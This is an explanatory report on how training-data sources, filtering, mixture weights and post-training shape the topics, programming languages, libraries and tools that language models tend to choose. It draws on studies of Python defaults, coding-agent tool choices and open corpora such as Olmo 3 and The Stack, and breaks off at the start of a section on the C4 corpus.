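# How training-data sources shape the topics, programming languages and web communities a language model favours

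## What does it mean for a model to prefer a topic?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, including web pages, forum threads, scientific papers and computer code. Many requests leave a choice to the model, and models tend to make the same choice repeatedly. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the first code for projects such as a low-latency trading platform, without naming a programming language. Compiled languages such as C++ and Rust suit such a platform because they run fast and give close control over memory. Python is slower and easier to write, yet it was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 pairings of model and project, and no response used Rust.

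Models may well favour Python because their training documents contained a great deal of it, but developers rarely disclose exactly which code they train on. Twist and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, along with the possibility that developers encouraged Python at a later stage of training.

A model has a topical preference when it repeatedly brings up a subject, programming language, tool or web community that the prompt (the text a user gives it) does not ask for. "Preference" here refers to how often this happens and does not imply a wish, taste or feeling. Models choose each next piece of text partly at random, so a single answer in Python does not show a preference. For this reason, Twist and colleagues collected 100 responses per project from each model.

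The same counting works without a task. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 topic-neutral prompts, which name no subject or task. One was the word "Actually," and others consisted only of punctuation. They collected 16,000 outputs from each of 16 models, cut off any passage that had collapsed into repetition, had another language model label each output by subject, and compared the subjects' shares. The mix of subjects shifted a little with the style of the prompt, but the main differences between model families remained when Kwon and Zou split the prompts at random.

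A model's preferences also depend on the language of the prompt. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that when 44 models were asked to pick a word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the answers to the English prompt. In Japanese and Polish the models favoured the word for cat, and in Persian the word for sky. Because a preference is always relative to a prompt, a percentage means little without the prompts used to measure it.

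### The stages at which a habit can form

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. A model can develop a preference for a topic at four of them: data collection, initial training, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and the assembly of the finished product.

Developers begin by gathering documents and discarding most of them. A document source is the site, forum, repository or publisher a document came from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can inspect. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, unusual length, internal repetition and languages other than English left about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 9.7 billion. Fewer than 4% of the original documents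 remained when the developers began to decide on proportions.

Language models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The mixture weight of a source is its share of the training tokens, after filtering and any repetition. This can differ a good deal from the source's share of the available text. In Olmo 3, code from the hosting site GitHub supplied 137 billion of the 9.31 trillion tokens in the pool, or about 1.5%. In the mix used for training, it supplied 409 billion tokens, or 6.89%, because the training run passed over the code about three times on average. The developers also adjusted the blend of languages within the code, and the result favours Python over Java and over Markdown, a notation for formatting text.

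Not every developer tunes the mix like this. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run documented for outside audit, each source's weight is proportional to its size on disk, and no document appears twice. A source may therefore have a large weight because a developer chose that weight, or only because the source is larger than others.

Developers next train the model on the pretraining corpus, the large body of text and code from which it first learns to predict the next token. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually follows more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the model is a base model, which continues any text it is given in the style of its training documents. To do this well, it has to infer what sort of document it is continuing. *Steerable by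 Design* (2026) illustrates this with a corpus made up only of Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit. The model's prediction is then an average of how each source would continue the text, weighted by how likely the text so far is to come from that source. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the whole continuation toward that style.

A base model will answer a question with more questions if that is how such text usually continues. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. This can strengthen or suppress a tendency the model learned from the corpus, or create a new one.

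Kwon and Zou saw this effect when they used a chat template. Chat products wrap each user message in such a template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking, often with standing instructions attached. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" then often drew a short question about what the user wanted to think through. Kwon and Zou attribute that reply to post-training, and they removed the template for their main experiment to see the behaviour underneath.

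Removing the template does not undo post-training, however, because the weights stay the same. In the repetitive passages that Kwon and Zou removed and studied separately, stock customer-service phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of the samples from Alibaba's Qwen models and 26.9% of those from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly downloadable models. Their measurements therefore do not reflect the pretraining corpus alone.

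The line between pretraining and post-training is also less sharp than the definitions imply. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens between the main pretraining run and post-training, and deliberately included example instructions and worked reasoning. The base model has therefore trained on text written for assistants before post-training begins.

The last influence comes when someone uses the model. A developer may name a preferred tool in standing instructions, and the product may fetch web pages and add them to the model's input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems for this reason. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A habit seen in ChatGPT may come from any of those parts.

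### Raising a subject, handling it, and citing pages about it

How often a model brings up a subject is different from how well it handles the subject when asked. In Kwon and Zou's data, for example, fewer than 0.2% of the GPT-OSS outputs concerned law, the lowest rate of the four model families they tested, yet they note that GPT-OSS does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Their explanation is that a legal question supplies context that a topic-neutral prompt lacks. That context makes legal text the likely continuation, so the model can use what it has learned about law. A benchmark score therefore does not measure preference, and a subject's absence from the output of topic-neutral prompts does not show that the model knows little about it.

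A more common mistake is to treat a chatbot's citations of retrieved pages as evidence about its training data. When a chatbot searches the web, software retrieves pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The chatbot would cite the same forum thread even if it had been posted that morning, long after training ended.

The citations reflect the product's search arrangements, which vary widely. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) covers 17,211 citations to 6,356 web domains. The most cited domain accounted for 3.1% of the citations on DeepSeek and 20.0% on Wenxin, a Chinese service. Most platforms cited many domains that the others rarely or never cited.

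Some links do come from the model itself. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) separates these "parametric" addresses, which the model produced from its weights, from those the search step returned. Only the parametric addresses can be evidence about training, and they may be scarce. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced 14 of them in 3,916 citations. The four platforms also differed most in these addresses. Their retrieved results were similar, with Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube near the top on every platform, so a study that pooled all the links would mostly measure search engines.

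The speed of a change in citations is another clue to its cause. *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (Axios, 2026) reports that the tracking firm Promptwatch saw Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fall by 86.4% in mid-August 2026, to about 0.5%. Promptwatch suspects a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but it has not ruled out a fault in its own data collection and calls the size of the drop provisional. If the drop is real, a change in search is far more likely to explain it than a change in pretraining, which takes weeks or months, and the Reddit threads in the training data would have stayed the same.

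### Two meanings of attribution

Researchers use "attribution" for two largely unrelated activities. One of them, data attribution, means estimating after training how much particular documents contributed to a particular behaviour, without changing the model. Methods range from plain text search to influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training document had been given slightly more or less weight in training.

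Such measurements can mislead because a document can resemble an output without having contributed to it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests whether various methods can identify the true source of an answer in a collection of 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles, written about invented subjects so that the source is known. It concludes that a fair test has to separate documents that support an answer from documents that only share its topic or wording. The problem is worse for topical preferences, since there may be no single fact to trace and almost any Python tutorial resembles almost any short Python program.

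The other activity takes place during training. Developers attach a source label to each document, such as the web domain "en.wikipedia.org" at the top of an article, and train the model on the label and text together. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that such labels help a model learn more from the same data, and in *Beyond URLs* (2025) a model trained with detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. But in experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labelled training left models worse at inferring the hidden structure of a text from a short prompt. Topic-neutral prompts are very short, so labelled and unlabelled models could plausibly differ in their topical preferences even when trained on identical documents, though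 these experiments did not test that.

*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model on tagged data so that it later prints a tag beside each answer naming the dataset the answer supposedly came from. The model needs different training to produce these tags, and each tag is itself a prediction that need not reflect a causal link between the dataset and the answer. In the same experiments, a separate one-billion-parameter model used to sort responses by dataset identified the correct one 97.95% of the time on average across five datasets. When sources differ as much as these did, an answer's surface features can be enough to identify its source.

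### Correlation and intervention

If a model trained on a Python-heavy corpus defaults to Python, that is only a correlation. Python's popularity could have filled the corpus and, separately, led developers to write Python examples for post-training or to target Python benchmarks. Any one of these could produce the default on its own. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen produces many multiple-choice questions because it was trained on exam material, which is likewise plausible, but nobody outside Alibaba can check it against the data.

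Showing that training data causes a preference requires an intervention, which here means training again on different data. In the simplest experiment, two models share a design, a number of training tokens and any post-training, but learn from different documents, and both then receive the same open prompts. Full-size runs cost too much to repeat often, so developers use small ones. To choose the Olmo 3 mix, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with different mixture weights, and fitted equations that predict test results from those weights. This does intervene on the data, but the finished models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and effects at one size may not carry over to another. The tests also measured competence, through how well each small model predicted reference answers. Nobody gave the small models a topic-neutral prompt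 and counted the topics in their output.

Even a well-run experiment cannot change one source without changing something else. If the token budget stays fixed, other text has to replace the removed forum posts, so the shares of other sources rise. If the budget shrinks, the model trains on less text. A drop in forum-like writing would be fairly easy to attribute to the missing posts, but an increase in legal or scientific writing could come from either the removal or the replacement text. Telling which requires another training run with different replacement text.

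## Which subjects, programming languages and tools do models keep choosing?

Studies that only prompt finished models can show which habits an explanation based on training data would have to account for, but they cannot determine where those habits come from.

### Subjects that appear without being asked for

Kwon and Zou sampled 16 models from four families: GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. They collected 256,000 outputs, each up to 4,096 tokens long, or roughly 3,000 English words. They left out the 3.8% of outputs to which the labelling model failed to assign a subject. Among the rest, 123 subjects had at least 50 outputs each, including archaeology, cooking and fashion. The four families clearly favoured different subjects.

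| Model family | Programming and mathematics, share of outputs | Religion, share of outputs | Advanced or expert level, share of programming outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

GPT-OSS has by far the strongest subject preference. More than half of its outputs from openings such as "Well," were technical, with programming at 27.1% and mathematics at 24.6%. The other families' preferences are weaker. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology at 7.6% and philosophy at 6.7%. Religion made up only about 5% of DeepSeek's outputs, but it stands out because the other families produced so little of it. Qwen is distinctive for format as much as subject, since many of its outputs are multiple-choice exam questions with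 answer options. Programming and mathematics were among the five most common subjects in every family.

The families also differed in what they wrote about programming. GPT-OSS mostly produced algorithm problems, many at university level, while the other families' outputs centred on particular languages. The leading language was Python for Llama and Qwen, and Fortran for DeepSeek. Fortran dates from the 1950s and is now used mainly in scientific computing. A model that simply repeated what is most common on the web would be unlikely to favour it, and Kwon and Zou don't explain why DeepSeek does. Their DeepSeek figures also average two models, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, which resembled each other less than the models within the other families did, so the percentages may describe one much better than the other.

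These habits rarely show in ordinary chat use because post-training has made models likely to follow the chat template's markers with a helpful reply, such as a clarifying question. The template narrows the output even when the request is clear. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Removing the template exposes more of a model's range, but the resulting shares in the table do not predict what a chatbot user will see.

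To explain these preferences, Kwon and Zou suggest that all four families trained on a lot of mathematics and programming, perhaps because popular benchmarks test both. They did not examine any training data, so this is a hypothesis, and post-training could explain the preferences instead. Both GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long solutions before answering. One of the printed GPT-OSS samples reads like an attempt at a programming-contest problem.

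One comparison suggests that post-training does not fully determine which subjects a model chooses. Qwen3-235B comes in two versions, only one of which is a reasoning model. Kwon and Zou compared the subject mixes of models on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and these two versions scored 0.93. That is only slightly below the score of about 0.94 they found when comparing the Qwen family's outputs on one half of the prompts with its outputs on the other half. This fits the idea that training shared by both versions largely determined their mix of subjects, although that shared training may include some post-training as well as pretraining.

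The repetitive passages that Kwon and Zou cut away also contain clues about training data. One Llama output repeated an invitation to follow someone on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, with addresses, like the foot of a blog post. Many such addresses were invalid or invented, and only one sample, from Llama, contained Facebook and Instagram links that worked in January 2026. A working link suggests that the model reproduced part of a page it had trained on, but a single case reveals little about Llama's sources in general. One DeepSeek passage is a data record in which "human" poses a mathematics question and "gpt" answers it, a format common in collections of chatbot conversations. This passage is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek may have memorised the record or only imitated the format.

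### Python, NumPy and the missing Rust

Twist and colleagues studied coding requests that give the model a task without specifying how to do it. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages below describe models that developers have long since replaced.

The first experiment concerned libraries, packages of ready-made code that a program can import. Twist and colleagues took 525 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, leaving out any whose description revealed a library used in the reference solution, and collected three responses per task from each model. For every model, the most used libraries were NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. Many of the tasks involve calculation or plotting, so some of this use is sensible. Comparing the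 responses with the benchmark's reference solutions gives a rough idea of how much is unnecessary.

The paper's best-known figure is that models use NumPy needlessly in "up to 45%" of cases. This is a percentage of the tasks in which a given model imported NumPy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported it in 340 tasks, and in 152 of those (45%) the reference solution did not use it. The lowest figure among the eight models was 35%. The paper also reports 192 of 305, where 305 is the number of tasks whose reference solution does not use NumPy. No single model imported NumPy in more than 165 of these, so 192 is apparently the number of tasks in which at least one model did.

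Both figures count a task if any of the three responses imported the library, which makes the habit look more frequent than counting each response would. An import that departs from the reference was not necessarily needless, since a task can have several good solutions and the prompt required at least one external library. That requirement does not seem to create the preference, because the same libraries remained the most used when Twist and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with looser wordings. Their use fell clearly only when the prompt asked for Python's built-in library unless something else was strictly necessary, and even then the external libraries used were the usual ones.

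Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, which Twist and colleagues also regard as a narrow range. The reference solutions to the same tasks use 34, so the count does not show that models draw on fewer libraries than the people who wrote the benchmark. Their comparison of rival libraries is more persuasive. Polars, a newer alternative to pandas, was gaining GitHub stars (a rough sign of developers' interest) twice as fast as pandas. No response used Polars, while pandas appeared in 58% of the tasks. When the models wrote web servers in Python, 88% of responses used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, released in 2018. Training data could explain this result, because a newer library has had less time to accumulate code and tutorials. The people who write post-training examples could also produce it by using the tools they know.

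Twist and colleagues tested which programming languages models choose, using six sets of benchmark tasks and removing every task that named a language. Depending on the model, Python appeared in responses to 90% to 97% of the tasks. The exception was AixBench, whose tasks come from comments in Java code. There, both Claude models used Java more often than Python, so a description can evidently carry traces of a language without naming it.

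Across the five projects for which Python is a poor fit, it was the most common language in 23 of the 40 pairings of model and project (58%), but the results varied by project. Python led for seven of the eight models on the trading platform, but for only two on a web server meant to handle heavy traffic, where JavaScript usually led. A different choice of five projects could have made the 58% much higher or lower. The figure is the share of pairings in which Python was the most common language, not the share of responses written in Python.

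Twist and colleagues then asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project. For the trading platform, seven of the eight put C++ first, yet none of those seven used C++ most often when writing the code. Across all 40 pairings of model and project, the top recommendation matched the most used language in only seven. The models could evidently give the conventional advice about C++, but they generally did not follow it when simply asked for code.

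Adding one sentence to the prompt changed which language the models used. Twist and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder to think step by step about the language, double-check the choice, or rank the candidates first. The top-ranked language then became the most used in 23 of 30 cases. Rust never appeared in the main experiment, but it appeared in 61% of GPT-4o-mini's responses for a parallel-processing library when the prompt asked for a ranking first. GPT-4o-mini was therefore able to write Rust but did not choose it by default under the original prompts.

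Twist and colleagues argue that Python's lead is larger than public code would lead us to expect. Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so a representative sample of GitHub should contain a more balanced mix of languages. They therefore suspect that model developers favoured Python at some stage of training. The argument assumes that a model chooses languages in the same proportions as its training data, but the proportions can differ. If Python is simply the most likely option, a model sampled at low temperature can choose it almost every time.

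The models also made similar choices of language and library. Twist and colleagues compared their rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. On the benchmark tasks, the median tau between pairs of models was 0.54 for languages and 0.53 for libraries. The researchers assume that this similarity comes from shared sources such as GitHub. On the open-ended projects, most of the correlations were too weak to be statistically significant.

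### The tools a coding agent installs

A coding agent edits files, installs packages and runs commands inside a project, so its choice of tool takes effect immediately. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In four small starter projects, they gave it requests that named no tool, such as "how do i deploy this?". The requests covered 20 categories of tool, each worded five ways, though not every category suited every project. Three runs of each prompt gave 2,430 responses, and 2,073 of them contained a clear main choice. In many of the others, the agent asked a question or requested permission before going ahead.

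Some choices were nearly uniform. The agent chose GitHub Actions, a service that tests and builds software automatically, in 152 of 162 choices in that category, and Stripe in 64 of 70 for payments. It chose Vercel all 86 times when hosting the two web projects written in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, but mostly chose Railway for the Python project. The agent clearly responds to the project it is given. This makes some of the agreement trivial, as Ong and Vikati acknowledge, because a project already built on FastAPI will get FastAPI.

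In 252 responses, the agent wrote its own code, such as a settings file that switches features on and off, where it could have installed a product. The share was 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5, 10.2% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Opus 4.6. Ong and Vikati also give an overall share of 12%, which is higher than any of the three. These figures are consistent only if the overall share is a percentage of the responses with a clear choice and the others are percentages of all 810 responses per model. In that case, the count rises from about 77 responses for Sonnet 4.5 to about 92 for Opus 4.6. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, especially since three runs of one prompt are not independent of each other. Ong and Vikati also read 50 of the custom-code responses themselves and found about a fifth ambiguous.

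The evidence for a shift toward newer tools is better. To connect a JavaScript program to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose the library Prisma, which dates from 2019, in 79% of cases and Drizzle, which dates from 2022, in the rest. Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle in 60% of cases, and Opus 4.6 chose it in all of them. These percentages are based on only about 15 responses per model.

Ong and Vikati take this as a sign that more recent training data shapes the choice of tools, but they could not change the data to test that. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the three models share the same base training corpus, and that the remaining differences come from later tuning. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also belong to the same generation, yet their use of Prisma differed about as much as that of the two Opus models. The age of the data does not obviously explain that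 gap.

Frequency in the training data does not explain every choice. Ong and Vikati list Redux, which keeps track of the state of a web interface, and Jest, which runs tests, among the tools that have a large market share but that the agent rarely chose. The agent mentioned Redux 23 times but chose it in none of the 88 cases in its category, and it chose Jest in 7 of 171. Older, widely used tools should have left more text on the web than their successors, so these results suggest the opposite of the pandas and Flask results. The two studies differ in models, dates and setting, and Claude Code also works under standing instructions from Anthropic, so there is no way to tell which difference matters. Ong and Vikati also concede that they cannot rule out that some favourites are simply better tools.

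### Free essays and free time

Another way to find a model's defaults is to give it a free choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 20 essays from a prompt that let it choose any topic, format and style.

Of the 400 essays, 336 were labelled "contemplative" in tone, while the next most common label applied to 19. The subjects varied more. Memory was the most common, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28, and silence, stillness and imperfection also recurred. The models seldom wrote to inform or instruct. Kwon and Zou, however, got a lot of technical text from their near-empty prompts, including from GPT-OSS-120B, which appears in both studies. An explicit invitation to write freely is probably itself a cue for a reflective essay.

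Wang and colleagues also gave each model 20 sessions of at most ten turns, with a command line, a web search and a tool for fetching pages. The prompt described the session as free time. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to choose the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that a few lines of code can draw, and Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news instead. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often misused the tools and stopped early.

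An empty command line suits small programs that produce visible output, so the setting may favour the Mandelbrot set, much as the essay prompt favours reflection. The Mandelbrot set and the Game of Life are also common in programming tutorials, which is consistent with models learning these preferences from training documents. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, and they state that they cannot tell which preferences come from pretraining.

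Wang and colleagues also used the essays to test whether these habits carry over to a choice between tasks. In each trial, a model read two questions, picked one and answered it. Most of the 200 questions came from Quora, but a language model wrote 20 of them by working backward from the free essays to questions that might have prompted them. Nearly every model preferred these 20 to the other kinds of question, including requests to explain a concept or fix a fault. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low. This suggests that the same subjects attract a model in both settings, but the 20 were also the only machine-written questions, and the models may have favoured something in their style.

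In a similar test with occupational tasks, models most preferred professional, scientific and technical work and least preferred real estate. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not readily explain them. The training corpus is therefore a possible source, since a model can pick up habits from its documents that no developer intended.

### How the measurement can shape the result

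In all these studies, a few options make up a large share of the models' choices when the prompt leaves room. A little context is enough to shift those choices, so the results depend partly on the prompt's wording. "Let's think step by step" names no subject, but it often precedes worked mathematics, and "This study analyzes" might begin a research abstract. As expected, Kwon and Zou found that mathematics and programming ranked high after the step-by-step openings, while medicine and biology were more common after the academic ones. A different mix of their six prompt styles would give different percentages. Their random splits of the prompts could not show how much, because both halves kept the styles in equal proportion. Wording is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-OSS and Llama, since both received the same prompts.

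Rewording the prompt changed the coding agent's leading tool in about 24% of cases. Some of that is ordinary variation, since all three runs agreed only 73% of the time when Ong and Vikati repeated the same prompt.

The order of the options matters as well when a model has to pick one of two. Wang and colleagues allowed for this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning paired choices into ratings. In their version the probability that a model picks the first option is

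P(first) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂ + α)/400))

where R₁ and R₂ are the ratings of the two options and α measures the pull of the first position. With equal ratings and no pull, the probability is one half. For Llama 3.3 70B on the occupational tasks, α came to 964, which puts the odds at 257 to 1 in favour of whichever of two equally rated tasks comes first. The method separates this pull from the ratings, but a model that nearly always takes the first option provides little evidence about the tasks themselves.

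Temperature is a sampling setting, and lowering it makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. Kwon and Zou kept it at 1.0 but excluded the least likely tokens, which together held roughly 10% of the probability at each step. Rare subjects may therefore appear less often in their data than they would if the models had sampled from all tokens. Twist and colleagues used each model's default temperature, which was 1.0 for the closed models and 0.6 or 0.7 for the open ones. The lower setting may be one reason the open models used fewer different libraries in the project tasks.

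Twist and colleagues also varied the temperature for two models, from 0 to 1.5, and Python's position hardly changed. The one large drop was in GPT-4o-mini's code for trading platforms, which was always in Python at temperatures up to 1.0 but in only 65% of responses at 1.5. The model rarely switched to another language, which it used in just 1% of responses at 1.5. Most of the remaining third must have contained no code that the researchers' software recognised.

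The temperature test also conflicts with a result from the main experiment. In the main experiment, at a temperature of 0.7, Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the parallel-processing library in C++ in all 100 responses. In the temperature test, it used Python in 56% to 69% of responses to the same request at every setting. Temperature is unlikely to be the reason, since the settings included 0.5 and 1.0, on either side of 0.7. Twist and colleagues give no other explanation, but the service that hosted the model may have changed something between the two tests. Even a unanimous result from 100 responses may not be repeatable.

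Programming languages are easy to count because code blocks usually carry a language label. Classifying subjects and tones takes judgment, which the other studies left to a language model. Kwon and Zou used GPT-OSS-120B to label the outputs, including its own. As a check, they had a Claude model and a Gemini model relabel 32,768 outputs. Any two of the three labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of these, and all three agreed on 63%. Mathematics and programming made up more than half of GPT-OSS's outputs whichever model did the labelling, so that finding looks secure. Gaps of two or three percentage points are less reliable, particularly between neighbouring subjects such as medicine and biology, which the labellers often confused.

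Ong and Vikati had Claude Code extract the choices from its own responses. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models under test, label the essays by theme and then merge similar themes over repeated rounds, with a target of 25. Merging can make the models look more alike than they are. An essay about a childhood kitchen and one about how the brain stores facts could both be grouped under memory, so the count of 38 depends partly on how broadly Llama defined that category.

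## Which sites and communities fill the training data?

Researchers need to know which documents a model was trained on to explain its habits by them, but developers of the leading commercial models keep this secret. A few projects publish their whole corpus, and researchers have audited several older collections that commercial developers also used. A closed model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, offers some indirect evidence of what it was trained on.

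### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Most web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and publishes regular snapshots of the pages it fetches. Ettinger and colleagues built the web part of Olmo 3's corpus from 104 snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. The raw pages are HTML, so software extracts the readable text before any filtering. Because the filters keep only English text, web communities that write in Polish or Japanese have almost no influence on this corpus, however large they are.

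The web is also full of copies, and unless duplicates are removed, a tutorial copied by a hundred sites would count a hundred times. Exact duplicates made up 67% of the pages that survived the filters, and near-duplicates made up 23% of the rest. Where pages were nearly identical, the developers kept the one crawled most recently. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers, which removed 14% of the text.

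Ettinger and colleagues scored the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small program that learns from examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples were questions and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and three collections of instructions and chatbot replies. The ordinary examples were a sample of web pages. A page therefore scores well when it resembles an answer to someone's question. This gives one Reddit forum and earlier chatbots an influence over the whole web portion that their token counts do not reflect.

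A second classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics, and the developers used their 30-million-parameter test models to help set each topic's share. The resulting mix contained a much higher proportion of science, mathematics, technology and software development than the web does. The developers judged the test models on benchmarks that prioritised science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the preferred mix changed when they used benchmarks with a different emphasis. Kwon and Zou could only suppose that benchmarks had pushed developers toward technical text. Olmo 3, which they did not test, is a documented case.

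In the last step, Olmo 3's developers repeated the best pages in each topic. In their illustration, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. For Olmo 2, the previous family, the web portion of the training data was simply the top 10% of deduplicated pages by classifier score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

A small invented example shows how far these steps can change a source's weight. Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 billion tokens, of which programming forums supply 20 billion, or 2%. Half of the forum text passes the quality filter, leaving 10 billion tokens, but only 180 billion of the other 980 billion tokens pass. The forums now supply 10 of 190 billion tokens, or 5.3%. If the training run passes over the forum text twice and everything else once, it sees 20 billion forum tokens in a total of 200 billion, and the forums' share is 10%. In general,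 the mixture weight of a source is

w = c·k·r / (sum of c·k·r over all sources)

where c is the source's share of the crawl, k is the fraction of its text that the filters keep, and r is the number of passes. The model in the example sees no more forum text than the crawl originally contained. The forums' share rises fivefold because the filters removed so much of everything else.

### Shares by source in an open corpus

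Olmo 3's published token counts allow the same comparison for a real corpus. The pool in this table is the text that remained after filtering and deduplication. An average of less than one pass means the run left out some of that text.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of pretraining mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
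| GitHub code | 1.5% | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.37% | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The share of mathematical web pages grew most, increasing sevenfold. Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data is about a hundredth of the 4.5% Meta reported for its first Llama model in 2023, though Llama's figure covers 20 languages and Olmo 3's excludes copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The largest row combines every kind of site, from recipe blogs to company pages, so the table cannot show how much any one community contributed.

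The shares change again in the 100-billion-token stage between pretraining and post-training. The developers label the sources of 57.5% of these tokens synthetic, meaning that a program, usually another language model, wrote or rewrote the text. Mathematics accounts for 19% and Python for another 10%, as much as all the ordinary GitHub code in this stage. To make the synthetic Python, the developers took Python files from GitHub, discarded those with errors, and had a language model rewrite the rest, first for style and then to improve the code itself. This produced only 10 billion tokens, compared with 409 billion tokens of code in pretraining, but they are all in one language and come late in training.

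The institute's next release, Olmo Hybrid, mainly changes the network's design. Ai2 (2026) reports that it matches Olmo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens.

### Programming languages in public code

Many open code corpora descend from The Stack, which the BigCode research collaboration first assembled from GitHub. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the first version held 3.1 terabytes of code in 358 languages, all under licences that allow redistribution. The second version draws mainly on Software Heritage, an archive of source code, and covers more than 600 languages. It also includes GitHub issues and pull requests, where developers report faults and discuss proposed changes, so a model trained on it can learn from what programmers write about their tools as well as from their code.

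The number of languages in such a collection is a poor guide to what a model trains on. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how cleaning and sampling reduced 67.5 terabytes of raw data to a training set of about 3 terabytes, or just over 900 billion tokens, even with other code-related datasets added. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) lists several filtered versions, one of which keeps more than 600 languages and another only 17. Olmo 3's code comes from Stack-Edu, a further selection that favours code with educational value. Such a filter probably keeps more tutorial-style programs than production code, which could affect which libraries appear in the training data as well as which languages.

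StarCoder's developers trained the 2023 code model on the first version of The Stack, limited to 86 languages that had more than 500 megabytes of data or ranked high in popularity indexes. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) gives 20 million Java files, 14 million C and C++ files and 12 million Python files, out of 305 million in all. Python therefore made up about 4% of the files and Java nearly 7%, though their shares of tokens may differ because files vary in length. Even so, the language was far from a majority of this corpus, which fits Twist and colleagues' view that Python's lead in models' code is larger than public code would predict.

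Olmo 3 offers one explanation for the gap. To choose the model's blend of programming languages, Ettinger and colleagues fixed code at 25% of a trial mix and varied only the languages within that quarter. The blend that favoured Python gave modest improvements on all but two of the coding benchmarks. Many popular benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP, consist of Python problems, so adding Python is an obvious way to raise scores. The suite also included MBPP problems translated into 17 programming languages, which should have reduced Python's advantage but evidently did not remove it. Developers who tune their data to similar tests could end up with a Python-heavy corpus without deciding to favour Python.

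### What audits of older corpora found

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is the best-studied web corpus. Google made it from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and used it to train its T5 model. Meta later took 15% of Llama's training data from it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines what C4 contains and what its filters removed.

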